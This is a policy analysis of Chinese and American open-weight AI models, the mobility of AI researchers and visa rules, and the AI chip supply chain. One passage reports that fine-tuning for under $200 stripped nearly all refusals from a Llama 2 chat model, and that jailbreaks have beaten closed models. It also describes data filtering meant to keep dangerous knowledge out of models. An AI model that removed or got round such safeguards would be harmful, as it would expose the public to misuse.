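A rival that downloads K3 gets a working system and its exact design. The files show, for example, that 24 of the 93 layers use a form of attention that looks back at every earlier token, while the other 69 use Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size. Moonshot claims Kimi Delta Attention lets the model write up to 6.3 times faster when its context is a million tokens long. Moonshot had already published the technique, but other engineers can now test it in a very large model.

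Outside researchers have already built on Moonshot's published work. *Complex KDA* (2026), by a mostly European group of academics, analyses and extends Moonshot's attention method. *GC-MoE K3* (2026) uses the published dimensions of K3's layers to design a different way of running its experts during text generation. Moonshot and its competitors can all adopt such work without paying for it. Chan notes that Zhipu and other Chinese laboratories have adopted a sparse attention method that DeepSeek developed.

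Open weights also make distillation easier, because whoever runs the teacher can record all of its token probabilities.

The weights don't show how Moonshot trained K3. Moonshot said that K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's, but *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, published before the weights came out, listed the training datasets and methods as undisclosed. Moonshot later released a technical report and three of its training tools, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026). A rival with all of this could improve K3, but to train a successor from scratch, it would still need its own data and a large cluster of chips, and would have to repeat many of Moonshot's experiments.

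The leading American laboratories gain relatively little from released model weights, because they have stronger models of their own. Smaller companies gain much more, because they can start from a model they could never have afforded to train.

### Why companies give models away

Alibaba can profit from giving Qwen away because it also runs China's largest cloud business, and customers who adopt Qwen need computers to run it on. Economists call products that people use together complements, and lowering the price of one raises demand for the other. Whether a free model pays off depends on how much of the new demand Alibaba captures. Suppose the model leads customers to spend an extra $1 billion on cloud computing, and Alibaba wins a fifth of that at a profit margin of 25%. It earns $50 million, so it loses money by releasing the model if it could have earned more by keeping it closed. This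 would explain why Alibaba gives away many smaller Qwen models but has kept its most powerful ones, such as Qwen3.6-Max and Qwen4-Max, closed.

DeepSeek has no large cloud business and is short of chips. When it released V4 in April 2026, it admitted that it could not serve the Pro version to most customers. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), Chris McGuire argues that the model's low price is irrelevant if DeepSeek cannot supply it. But the weights were open, so companies with more chips could supply it instead. DeepSeek gains users and influence this way but not necessarily income, so limited capacity does not fully explain why it releases its weights. In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that engineers take pride in seeing others follow their work, and that openness therefore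 helps a company attract talent. He also doubted that secrecy would protect a lead for long.

Moonshot sells access to the same models it gives away, so it has more to lose from other hosts but also more to gain from publicity. Chen's *Chinese unicorn Moonshot launches AI model Kimi K2 in red-hot open-source market* described the 2025 release of K2 as a bid for fresh attention as DeepSeek and others competed for the same developers. K3's launch certainly got attention, and it contributed to a sharp fall in American and South Korean chip shares. Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) cites Bloomberg reports that Moonshot's recurring revenue passed $1 billion a year in August and that the company may list its shares in Hong Kong in early 2027. Moonshot has evidently made sales despite its openness, but the stricter K3 licence suggests that it did not want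 large hosts to take its business without paying.

Releasing weights also lets all three Chinese companies reach customers who would never send data to a server in China. A foreign bank, for example, can run Qwen on its own machines or rent it from a local host. American companies have less reason to release weights for this purpose because most foreign customers trust them more. This difference helps explain why the Chinese laboratories release stronger open models than their American rivals.

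Meta is, or used to be, the American exception. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2024 that selling access to models was not Meta's business. He hoped that Llama would become an industry standard and that Meta would never depend on a competitor's closed AI as its apps had depended on Apple's phones. Even then, the Llama licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. A year later Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released, citing safety. Llama's successors include both open and closed models. Cost probably mattered too, since Meta had begun to spend far more on AI researchers and data centres and needed a return. The hope of setting a standard had also faded, and Chan reports that Qwen has overtaken Llama in popularity among developers.

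### How widely people use open models

Chinese open-weight models lead American ones on several public measures, none of which directly tracks use. Longpre and colleagues found that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of Hugging Face downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, and American developers for 15.8%, the first time China had led. DeepSeek and Qwen alone made up 14%. Chan adds that developers have built more derivatives of Chinese models than of American ones.

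More than half of the downloads in this study are attributed to neither country. Individuals without an affiliation account for 33.8%, and international or online groups for 23.8%. When one of these groups compresses a Qwen model and posts the result, downloads of that version count toward the group and not Alibaba. Both countries therefore have more influence than their shares indicate, and the gap between them could be wider or narrower than it appears.

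Download counts can greatly overstate use because software makes many downloads automatically. For example, vLLM, a popular program for running language models, downloads a small, outdated Meta model whenever its developers test their code. Longpre and colleagues tried to correct for this by counting only one download per user per day and, in the national comparison, leaving out models more than a year old. They counted 2.2 billion downloads across all countries from June 2020 to August 2025. China's industry ministry claims over 10 billion for Chinese models alone, according to *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026). That figure covers an extra year of rapid growth, but it probably also includes many repeated and automatic downloads.

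Download counts can also understate use, since a hosting company may serve thousands of customers from one copy. Most downloads have little to do with frontier AI. The median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million parameters, while Kimi K3 is nearly 7,000 times as large.

OpenRouter counts the tokens that models process on its platform. The Straits Times' *As the US ups the stakes on AI* reports that Chinese models' share of the tokens used by American firms there rose from 1.2% in December 2024 to 58% in July 2026. The newspaper attributes much of this rise to price, because Chinese open-weight models cost 60% to 90% less than Anthropic's and OpenAI's closed models. People's Daily reports that Chinese models processed 119.1 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in one week of November.

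Those figures exaggerate China's share of the wider market. Companies that have settled on OpenAI or Anthropic can buy from them directly, while OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices and switch. Longpre and colleagues decided against using its data for similar reasons. The platform is also small. Its November figure comes to 17 trillion tokens a day, whereas People's Daily puts daily use within China at more than 500 trillion.

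Closed models still account for 80% of usage and 95% of revenue, according to research cited by Longpre and colleagues. Evidence that large companies use open models is mostly anecdotal. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, has said that its customer-service agent relies heavily on Qwen, and the Chinese display maker BOE built a manufacturing model on domestic open models. Companies don't have to report which models they run on their own servers, so this part of the market is largely uncounted.

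### What Beijing and Washington want from open models

Xi Jinping attended China's main AI conference for the first time in July 2026, the week K3 launched. He pledged support for open-source models and called AI an "international public good". At the conference, China founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), based in Shanghai and aimed largely at developing countries. Xi promised these countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years. Open weights make the offer more attractive to governments that want to keep data at home.

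Yet Chinese officials were already discussing how to keep the best models in China. Capacity's *China reportedly weighs up AI and chip export controls* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the commerce ministry had spoken to companies including Alibaba and ByteDance about whether foreigners should be able to download their models' weights. Companies replied that tighter controls would reduce their adoption abroad, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* explains that the options ranged from simple registration to keeping the most capable models inside the country. In October Beijing proposed export restrictions on certain advanced models. Mint reports that the proposals cover technologies linked to malware and tools that find software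 vulnerabilities.

The US government wants more American open models and fewer Chinese ones in use. The White House encouraged open models in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, and in *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025) it announced a programme to export complete packages of American hardware, models and applications. Neither policy changes American companies' commercial reasons for keeping their models closed. Chan suggests financial incentives for releasing strong open models alongside the paid ones.

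The restrictions so far are narrow. In late July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and other companies' products developed with DeepSeek's models. The order became public on 19 October. Boston 25 News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* reports that the department's concerns include DeepSeek's servers in China and Chinese authorities' possible access to sensitive data. These are good reasons to avoid DeepSeek's own app, but they apply much less to a copy of the weights on an American server, where the remaining worries are weak safeguards or behaviour deliberately trained into the model. China's commerce ministry called the order discriminatory and threatened to take "all necessary measures", according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026).

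A panel of US agencies has approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration held off on the listings to avoid friction with Beijing, and *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found no such listing of Chinese open-weight companies by mid-October. A listing would make it harder for DeepSeek to buy American technology, but it would not by itself stop Americans from downloading its models.

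Officials have considered a measure that might do more. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* describes a draft order that would make American companies liable for security breaches involving the Chinese models they host. The government can't find every copy of Kimi K3, but relatively few companies have the accelerators to offer it to the public, and they would probably take the legal risk seriously. Small models that run on a laptop would escape such a rule.

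### Does openness spread power or give away an advantage?

Supporters of open weights argue that they prevent a few companies and governments from deciding who may use advanced AI. A customer who has downloaded K3, for example, can keep using it whatever the US or Chinese government decides. Concern about such control grew in June 2026, when OpenAI, under pressure from the Trump administration, initially limited its GPT-5.6 models to organisations the government had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that such limits could shift foreign sales to Chinese competitors.

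But that customer still needs chips to run the model and will soon want a newer one. If Beijing stops companies from posting their best weights, foreign users' models will gradually fall behind. Longpre and colleagues make the related point that, among open-weight developers, those with more computing power and expertise still have the advantage.

Open weights also let outsiders measure a model's internal activity, test it in private and publish what they find, all without asking its developer for access. This scrutiny is limited because developers increasingly withhold the training data. Among the Hugging Face downloads that Longpre and colleagues studied in detail, the share that were of models with available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to about 39% by 2025. Researchers who can't see the data will struggle to tell whether a model solved a test problem or had memorised the answer.

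The effect on national leads is harder to judge. McGuire points out that DeepSeek V4 was weaker than the best American models and sees no sign in it that China was closing the gap. In the same Council on Foreign Relations article, Michael Horowitz replies that a second-best model can still matter greatly if it is cheap and open enough to spread. Both can be right, because releasing a model that trails the frontier does not give away the leader's best technology but does limit what the leader can charge for slightly older abilities. K3.1 Pro costs a third less than K3, and in Moonshot's own tests it scored within a percentage point of Claude Opus 5.5 on one set of programming tasks. If a leading American laboratory released its best model, rivals would immediately gain the abilities it now sells.

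The most serious objection to open weights is that users can remove the safeguards. In 2023, Lermen and colleagues removed nearly all refusals from Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model by fine-tuning it for less than $200. Chan says Chinese models are already worse than American ones at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around safeguards. Defenders of openness reply that people jailbreak closed models too, as happened to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch, and that companies can use open models to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Still, a closed provider can at least block an abusive account or withdraw the model.

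Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model before releasing it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering material related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Even 10,000 steps of further training on such material largely failed to restore the knowledge, but the models could still use dangerous information included in the prompt.

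Moonshot took a similar approach with K3.1 Pro and removed cybersecurity data from its training. In the company's own test of finding and exploiting software weaknesses, K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the problems, compared with 90.5% for a version without the restrictions. It failed twice as often but still solved most of the problems, probably because finding flaws in software takes much of the same knowledge as writing it.

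## Where AI researchers train, work and may travel

Moonshot AI's researchers remember many of the failed experiments behind Kimi K3, which the files posted with the model don't record. Some of these researchers will eventually work for a competitor, and laboratories pay a great deal to hire such people from each other. The American and Chinese governments worry more about researchers going from one country to the other, and both have made this harder.

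### What a researcher knows that a paper leaves out

Sociologists call knowledge tacit when people can use it but struggle to put it into words. In the early 1970s, Harry Collins followed several laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser from a published design. The only laboratories that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one, and some failed even with that help.

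Experience helps engineers run large training jobs. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 describes a 54-day stretch of training on up to 16,384 H100s in which the job stopped unexpectedly 419 times, about once every three hours. Most of the stoppages had mundane causes such as faulty chips, and software handled nearly all of them. Other problems require judgement. If the model's error suddenly jumps, for example, engineers have to decide whether to wait for it to settle or go back to a saved copy of the weights and change something. Someone who has been through several large runs will recognise more of these problems and waste less of the cluster's time.

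Much of researchers' other knowledge would be easy to write down, but their employers keep it confidential. Suppose a laboratory is considering ten changes to its training method and needs a week on its spare accelerators to test each one. A new colleague who has seen seven of them fail elsewhere could save it seven weeks, if those changes would also have failed on its own model. Experienced researchers also know whom to ask about a fault, because they remember which former colleague fixed it, and they know whether an impressive published result held up when others tried it.

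This knowledge loses value as methods change. A researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 can't explain how the company trained a model in 2026. One person also can't bring a training system that hundreds of engineers maintain, which is one reason companies like to hire whole teams.

### Moves between companies

A Californian laboratory can do little to stop an employee from joining a competitor. A state law from 1872 voids almost all non-compete agreements, in which employees promise not to work for a rival for some time after they leave. Trade-secret law still forbids them to take files or disclose confidential methods. In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had accepted a job at OpenAI and then copied confidential files before he resigned. Copying files leaves traces, but an employer would struggle to prove that a former researcher avoided an unproductive approach because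 of something learned in the old job.

State law seems to affect how often workers change employers. In a 2006 study, the economists Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer found that college-educated men in Silicon Valley's computer industry did so more often than those in computer clusters outside California. Rates were similarly high in California's other computer clusters, which suggests that state law plays a part. But they were not as high in other Californian industries, so the law can't be the whole explanation.

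Other places let employers restrict departing staff more. Google DeepMind has reportedly held some departing staff in London to non-competes of up to a year, on full pay. Chinese law allows non-competes of up to two years for senior staff and others with access to secrets, if the employer pays compensation. Researchers still move between companies, as Luo Fuli did in 2025 when she joined Xiaomi to lead work on its MiMo models after working on DeepSeek's V2 model.

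Many of today's competitors began when researchers left an older laboratory. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers founded Mistral in 2023. All eight researchers who wrote the transformer paper eventually left Google, and seven of them started companies. Google rehired one of the seven, Noam Shazeer, in 2024 through a reported $2.7 billion deal with his start-up, Character.AI.

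Pay offers rose sharply in 2025, when Meta was recruiting for a new "superintelligence" laboratory. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was exaggerating how widely Meta made such offers. A $100 million bonus can make sense given how much AI companies spend on compute. A researcher who cut Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure by just over 1% in the first half of 2026 would have saved the company $100 million.

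Researchers also choose employers for reasons other than money. The venture-capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to leave Anthropic for OpenAI. At least two of Meta's new recruits went back to OpenAI within weeks.

This movement of researchers probably helps keep the American laboratories close in capability. Google, Anthropic and xAI each released a reasoning model within six months of OpenAI's o1 preview. But they could also learn from o1 itself and, starting in January 2025, from DeepSeek's paper, so it is unclear how much of their speed came from hiring.

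### Who stays in the United States

Moves between countries are easier to count because researchers' papers usually name their employers. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) started with a sample of 675 authors whose papers NeurIPS had accepted in 2019. Of these, 100 had taken their first degree in China, a rough indication of where they came from, and were doing research at American institutions. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

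Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors. The rest were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts. Because the study covered only 100 people, the true share who stayed could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 92%. Even 79% would be high, given the obstacles these people faced. The first Trump administration had discussed banning all Chinese students, and prosecutors had charged a number of Chinese researchers in cases that often collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the US government.

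The number of departures is a poor measure of their importance, because a single person can found a laboratory. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten who left, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and returned to China, where he founded Moonshot in 2023. Of the others, one also founded a start-up, two took leading roles at large technology companies and five became professors at top Chinese universities.

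Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart's updated study of DeepSeek's staff for the Hoover Institution (2026) covers the 356 people who wrote the company's seven main papers. Among those who had worked or studied in more than one country, 70.3% ended up in China. Thirteen had spent at least five years in the United States, and most of them had gone back. These findings need not contradict the Carnegie result, because the study includes only people who contributed to a Chinese company's papers. That sample naturally contains many who returned and few who stayed away, so it can't show how likely a Chinese researcher in America is to go home.

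DeepSeek shows that China can build a leading laboratory mostly from researchers trained at home. Johnston and Zegart found career histories for 271 of the authors, and 145 of those, or 53.5%, had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions. The 85 authors without a known history may well have published little before they joined DeepSeek, in which case the true share is probably higher. Their earlier study, Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (2025), found a similar share among 223 authors.

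Foreign experience still matters at DeepSeek. Eighty of its authors have had an American affiliation, and they are the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each. Only ten of the 31 people who appear on all seven papers have spent their whole careers in China.

The Economist's *China's lead in the battle for AI talent* reports that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek-R1 held a degree from outside China. This suggests a more home-grown team than Johnston and Zegart describe, but both accounts can be right, because a research visit or an internship creates a foreign affiliation without a degree. Johnston and Zegart also relied on OpenAlex, an automated catalogue of publications, and such catalogues sometimes confuse researchers who have the same name.

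### Where new researchers go

The Economist also examined a random sample of 600 NeurIPS 2025 papers by almost 4,000 authors. It used the same method as MacroPolo, a now-closed think tank that studied the 2019 and 2022 conferences. MacroPolo's last edition of that work, *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), treats NeurIPS authors as roughly the top fifth of AI researchers. The table combines The Economist's and MacroPolo's results with those of Sheehan and Zhuang.

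| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree in China | 29% | 47% | about 50% |
| Of these, now work in China | about a third | 58% | 68% |
| All authors working at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| All authors working at American institutions | 59% | 42% | 32% |

Most of the rise in the share of authors with Chinese first degrees came before 2022. Since then, China's share of authors has grown mainly because more Chinese graduates work at home. If the share of these graduates working in China had stayed at 58%, the rise in Chinese first degrees from 47% to 50% of authors would have added less than two percentage points to China's share.

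The American share fell by nearly half between 2019 and 2025, while the number of papers NeurIPS accepted almost quadrupled, from 1,428 to 5,290. If the number of authors per paper stayed about the same, the number of authors at the conference probably about doubled for the United States and rose roughly twelvefold for China. The Economist projects that by 2028 top researchers in China could outnumber those in America by two to one. Extending the changes since 2022 in a straight line gives China 46% and the United States 22%, but both shares changed less in that period than in the previous three years.

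High retention in America is compatible with these figures, because the Carnegie study followed people who had already arrived. Let S be the number of Chinese-trained researchers in the United States and r the share of them who stay for the next six years. N is the number of new Chinese-trained researchers who enter the field in that time, and a is the share of them who go to the United States. After six years the number in the United States is:

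`S_new = r × S + a × N`

Suppose there are 1,000 Chinese-trained researchers, 600 in America and 400 in China. If 87% of those in America stay (r = 0.87), 522 are still there six years later. Meanwhile, 2,000 new researchers have entered the field, and 30% of them, or 600, have gone to America. America now has 1,122 of the 3,000. Its total has nearly doubled, but its share has fallen from 60% to 37%. If nobody had left, its share would still have fallen to 40%.

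These invented numbers are close to the real ones. In 2019, 56% of the Chinese-trained authors at NeurIPS worked at American institutions. By 2025, at most 32% did, because 68% worked in China. In the example, America would gain much more by attracting new researchers than by persuading the last 13% to stay.

Other data also suggest that fewer people are coming. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. However, its detailed figures show net flow (arrivals minus departures), which fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. That fall could reflect fewer arrivals, more departures or both. The figures are 12-month rolling averages. If the underlying counts are monthly, the 2022 peak comes to about 3,900 people a year, less than 2% of the 220,520 AI authors and inventors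 that Stanford HAI counts in the country. The total would therefore change slowly even if the inflow stopped. The data provider does not track talent in China, so the figures may miss much of the movement between China and the United States.

Universities supply many of the newcomers. Non-citizens receive nearly half of the AI-relevant doctorates in the United States, according to the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025). FASEB, a federation of American biology societies, reports in its *Washington Update* that the number of international science and engineering students fell 9% between 2024 and 2025. Most of that decline came from a 24% drop in master's students from India, so the overall figure is weak evidence about the Chinese doctoral students who later staff AI laboratories.

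### What conference papers miss

NeurIPS papers are a poor guide to who works at the frontier laboratories. The best researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic may write no conference papers for years because their employers are secretive. Chinese academics often need such papers for promotion, and Chinese companies publish more freely. These differences make China's share of NeurIPS authors larger than its share of frontier researchers. Few of the engineers who keep big training jobs running appear as authors either, since their work seldom produces a paper.

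Lists of laboratory staff supply some of the missing data. The Economist examined 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 and found that 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. The contributors include people in marketing, design and management, so the share among researchers is probably higher. According to a leaked list, half of the staff at Meta's superintelligence laboratory were from China. Among NeurIPS authors at American institutions, 35% have a Chinese first degree, about as many as have an American one. The estimates vary widely because they cover different groups, but Chinese researchers do a large part of the work even at the most secretive American companies.

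### American visa rules

An American employer that wants a foreign specialist often applies for an H-1B, a temporary visa for skilled workers. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 charge on new applications, which had previously cost between $2,000 and $5,000. The charge mainly affected people hired from abroad, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump’s $100,000 H-1B fee blocked again*. Foreign graduates of American universities could often switch from a student visa without the charge. It also did not apply to renewals, according to Mint's *Trump’s $100,000 H-1B fee hits legal hurdle*.

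Courts have since stopped the government from collecting the fee. A federal judge in Boston ruled for 20 states that challenged it, as CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026) reported in June. A judge in California also blocked it on 30 September, less than two weeks after Trump extended it for a year. National Law Review's *Federal Court Issues New Order Blocking Agency Implementation of $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026) confirmed that employers did not have to pay in October 2026, though the government was appealing the Boston ruling and intends to collect the fee if it wins. The Department of Homeland Security has separately proposed a fee of $103,265 for applications that count towards the annual limit on H-1B visas.

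A laboratory that offers a researcher millions of dollars can easily afford a $100,000 visa charge. It may also benefit from the replacement of the visa lottery with a system that favours better-paid and more skilled applicants, a change described in Financial Express' *Huge relief for Indian H-1B workers*. A young start-up or a university would find the charge much harder to pay. Unlike the original charge, the proposed fee would mostly spare universities, because they are exempt from the annual visa limit.

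Student visas probably matter more, because most Chinese researchers in American laboratories first came as students. The US government has revoked the visas of some Chinese students with ties to Beijing. In 2025, Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' links with Chinese institutions. For *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, KrASIA interviewed students at NeurIPS 2025, where ByteDance, Ant Group and other Chinese companies had recruiting booths. One Princeton student was considering a job at ByteDance and said that frontier AI work was now possible in China too. The article also cites Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI for Tencent and became its chief AI scientist.

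Supporters of tighter rules want to prevent theft. Sheehan told KrASIA that nobody knows what percentage of people engage in espionage, but that Chinese researchers do between a quarter and a third of American AI research, and he finds it hard to imagine espionage causing losses on that scale. This is a strong argument against broadly excluding Chinese researchers, but a weaker one against careful checks for a few sensitive jobs, because a single secret can be worth more than many ordinary papers. Refusing students entry prevents them from learning secrets in American laboratories, but they may well end up strengthening Chinese laboratories instead.

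### China's travel approvals

China has begun to restrict foreign travel by leading private-sector AI staff, much as it does for nuclear scientists. In May 2026 The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, said that some founders, executives and researchers at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel abroad. Officials choose them for their importance to the country as well as their rank. Previously, some engineers only had to report their travel plans. The government has not published the rules, so outsiders don't know how many people they cover.

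The restrictions have since spread to relatives. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), also based on Bloomberg's unnamed sources, reported in September that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives needed approval even for short trips. An executive whose family must stay in China is less likely to take a job abroad. Separate rules that took effect on 15 September allow exit bans on people whom the authorities consider a danger to industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

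The approvals may well prevent some leaks. A researcher who can't attend a conference in San Diego can't be recruited there or tell other attendees what went wrong with the last training run. But Chinese laboratories already publish many of their methods, so the rules protect only what they have not published. The rules also keep these researchers from talking informally with their American counterparts. Since the American laboratories are ahead and publish less, China may lose more from the rules than it gains.

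Recruitment could also suffer. Bloomberg suggests that ambitious engineers may have to choose between staying in China and leaving earlier in their careers, before officials consider them important. Chinese researchers abroad face a similar choice, because those who return to senior jobs may find it hard to leave again. So far, though, more have been returning. Among Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees, the share who had returned rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. China's Qiming Plan offers returnees salaries above 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), research grants and help with housing.

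None of the conference studies can show the effect of the new restrictions yet. Authors submitted papers for NeurIPS 2025 in May 2025, four months before the H-1B charge and a year before Bloomberg reported the travel approvals. If the approvals deter people from returning, the share of returnees should stop rising over the next few conferences. But American visa policy encourages them to return, so the two effects will still be hard to separate.

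### Meta's purchase of Manus

Beijing's fear of losing people grew after Meta bought Manus, an AI agent that can browse the web and write reports on its own. Butterfly Effect, the start-up that made Manus, was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that the company became a Singapore company in the summer of 2025 and laid off staff in China. Meta acquired it on 29 December for about $2 billion.

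China blocked the deal in April 2026 on national-security grounds. Both companies were by then outside the country, but China barred two of the co-founders from leaving during its investigation, according to the *Financial Times*. Beijing gave Meta several weeks to restore the Chinese assets and remove any transferred data and technology from its systems. The Decoder's *Meta scrambles to unwind Manus deal as Beijing's deadline looms* explains that this was difficult because Meta had already built Manus's technology into its own products and the investors had received their money.

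Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026) reported that by June Meta had separated its data from Manus and the founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back. In August, Manus told some users that it would delete the data they had created since the acquisition. In September, TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reported that the founding team was running the company independently again.

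Even if Meta deletes the code, its engineers will still know what they learned in several months of working with the Manus team. The direct loss to China was probably modest, since Manus relied heavily on other companies' models, including Claude. Beijing was more likely trying to discourage other founders from moving a Chinese start-up to Singapore and selling it to an American company. Some will now stay in China and look for Chinese buyers. Others may conclude that Manus moved too late, and start their companies abroad before they have a product or a team that Beijing would want to keep.

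## How AI chips are made and who can withhold them

Governments can control chips more easily than ideas or people. A researcher can start work in another country within months, but an advanced chip factory takes years to build, and some of its machines have only one supplier in the world. A government can seldom control chips alone, however, because companies in several countries contribute to every leading accelerator.

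### From a design to a running data centre

Nvidia's engineers write code describing what the circuits in its Blackwell accelerator should do, and electronic design automation (EDA) software turns that code into a layout of 208 billion transistors and checks it for errors. The layout has to follow the manufacturing rules of a particular factory, so the EDA companies work with TSMC on each new process long before customers use it.

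TSMC then builds the circuits on wafers, thin discs of silicon. A lithography machine projects the pattern of one layer onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines etch material away or add more. TSMC repeats this for dozens of layers over several months, then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. Each Blackwell chip contains two large dies.

These dies calculate faster than ordinary memory can supply them with data, so Blackwell also has eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of thin memory chips joined by vertical wires. In TSMC's CoWoS packaging ("chip on wafer on substrate"), the dies and the memory sit side by side on a layer of dense wiring. Server makers, mostly Taiwanese, then assemble the accelerators into racks. A rack of 72 uses about 120 kilowatts, as much as a hundred American homes.

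The table lists who dominates each stage. TSMC's share of fabrication, from The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), covers all contract chipmaking, so its share of AI chips is much higher. The packaging share is a forecast for 2027 by the research firm DIGITIMES, published in 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. The HBM shares come from Rhodium Group, as does the time needed for a rare-earth mine, for which it cites the International Energy Agency (IEA). The lithography date comes from *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026). The remaining shares come from TrendForce (software), Stanford HAI (accelerators), Foxconn (servers), Global Energy Monitor (turbines) and the IEA (rare earths). The remaining replacement times are rough estimates for a well-funded newcomer.

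| Stage | Leading suppliers | Share | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence (US), Siemens EDA (German-owned) | About 74% together in 2024 | 5–10 years |
| Accelerator design | Nvidia (US) | Over 60% of installed AI computing capacity | 2–4 years, longer for the software around it |
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | Late 2030s for China |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan); Samsung (South Korea); SMIC (China) | 72.5%; 5.9%; 5.4% | 3–5 years for a factory, longer to match TSMC's quality |
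| HBM | SK hynix and Samsung (South Korea); Micron (US) | About 85%; 15% | 3–6 years |
| Packaging | TSMC | 85.8% of high-end AI accelerators | 1–3 years |
| Servers | Foxconn and others (Taiwan) | About 40% for Foxconn, by its own account | 1–2 years |
| Power: gas turbines | GE Vernova (US), Siemens Energy (Germany), Mitsubishi Heavy (Japan) | About two-thirds of capacity under construction | 3–5 years |
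| Rare-earth refining | China | 91% in 2024 | About 8 years for a new mine |

### Why so few companies can do it

Chipmaking favours the largest company. 聯合新聞網's *純晶圓代工 台積電連連稱霸！連續兩季拿下73%市占率* (2026) quotes the analyst Lu Hsing-chih, who puts TSMC's capital spending at $62 billion in 2026 and expects at least $93 billion in 2027. TSMC can afford this because it has sales of about $160 billion a year at its second-quarter rate. Samsung's contract chipmaking business has sales of about $13 billion a year, so it would have to invest nearly five times that to match TSMC's spending in 2026.

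TSMC's experience is just as hard to match. A speck of dust or a slight misalignment can ruin a die, and large dies are more likely to contain a defect. In a simple model, the share of dies without a defect is:

`Y = e^(−A × D)`

Here A is the area of the die in square centimetres and D is the average number of defects per square centimetre. A large AI die has an area of about 8 square centimetres. With D at 0.1, 45% of the dies are perfect, but with D at 0.3, only 9% are. Chip designers make many imperfect dies usable by switching off the damaged part, so real yields are higher. Still, a factory with three times as many defects must process far more wafers for the same output. Engineers reduce D by tracing faults on many thousands of wafers, and TSMC has the most wafers to learn from.

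The factory's machines have long supply chains of their own. ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines are the most extreme case. The smallest detail that a lithography machine can print is roughly:

`k × wavelength / NA`

NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k, which depends on the process, is about 0.3. The older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The best, called immersion machines, put water between the lens and the wafer to reach an NA of 1.35, so they can print details of about 43 nanometres. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and with an NA of 0.33 it can print details of about 12 nanometres. A factory without EUV can expose the same layer several times with DUV, as SMIC does for Huawei's chips, but this takes longer and lowers the yield.

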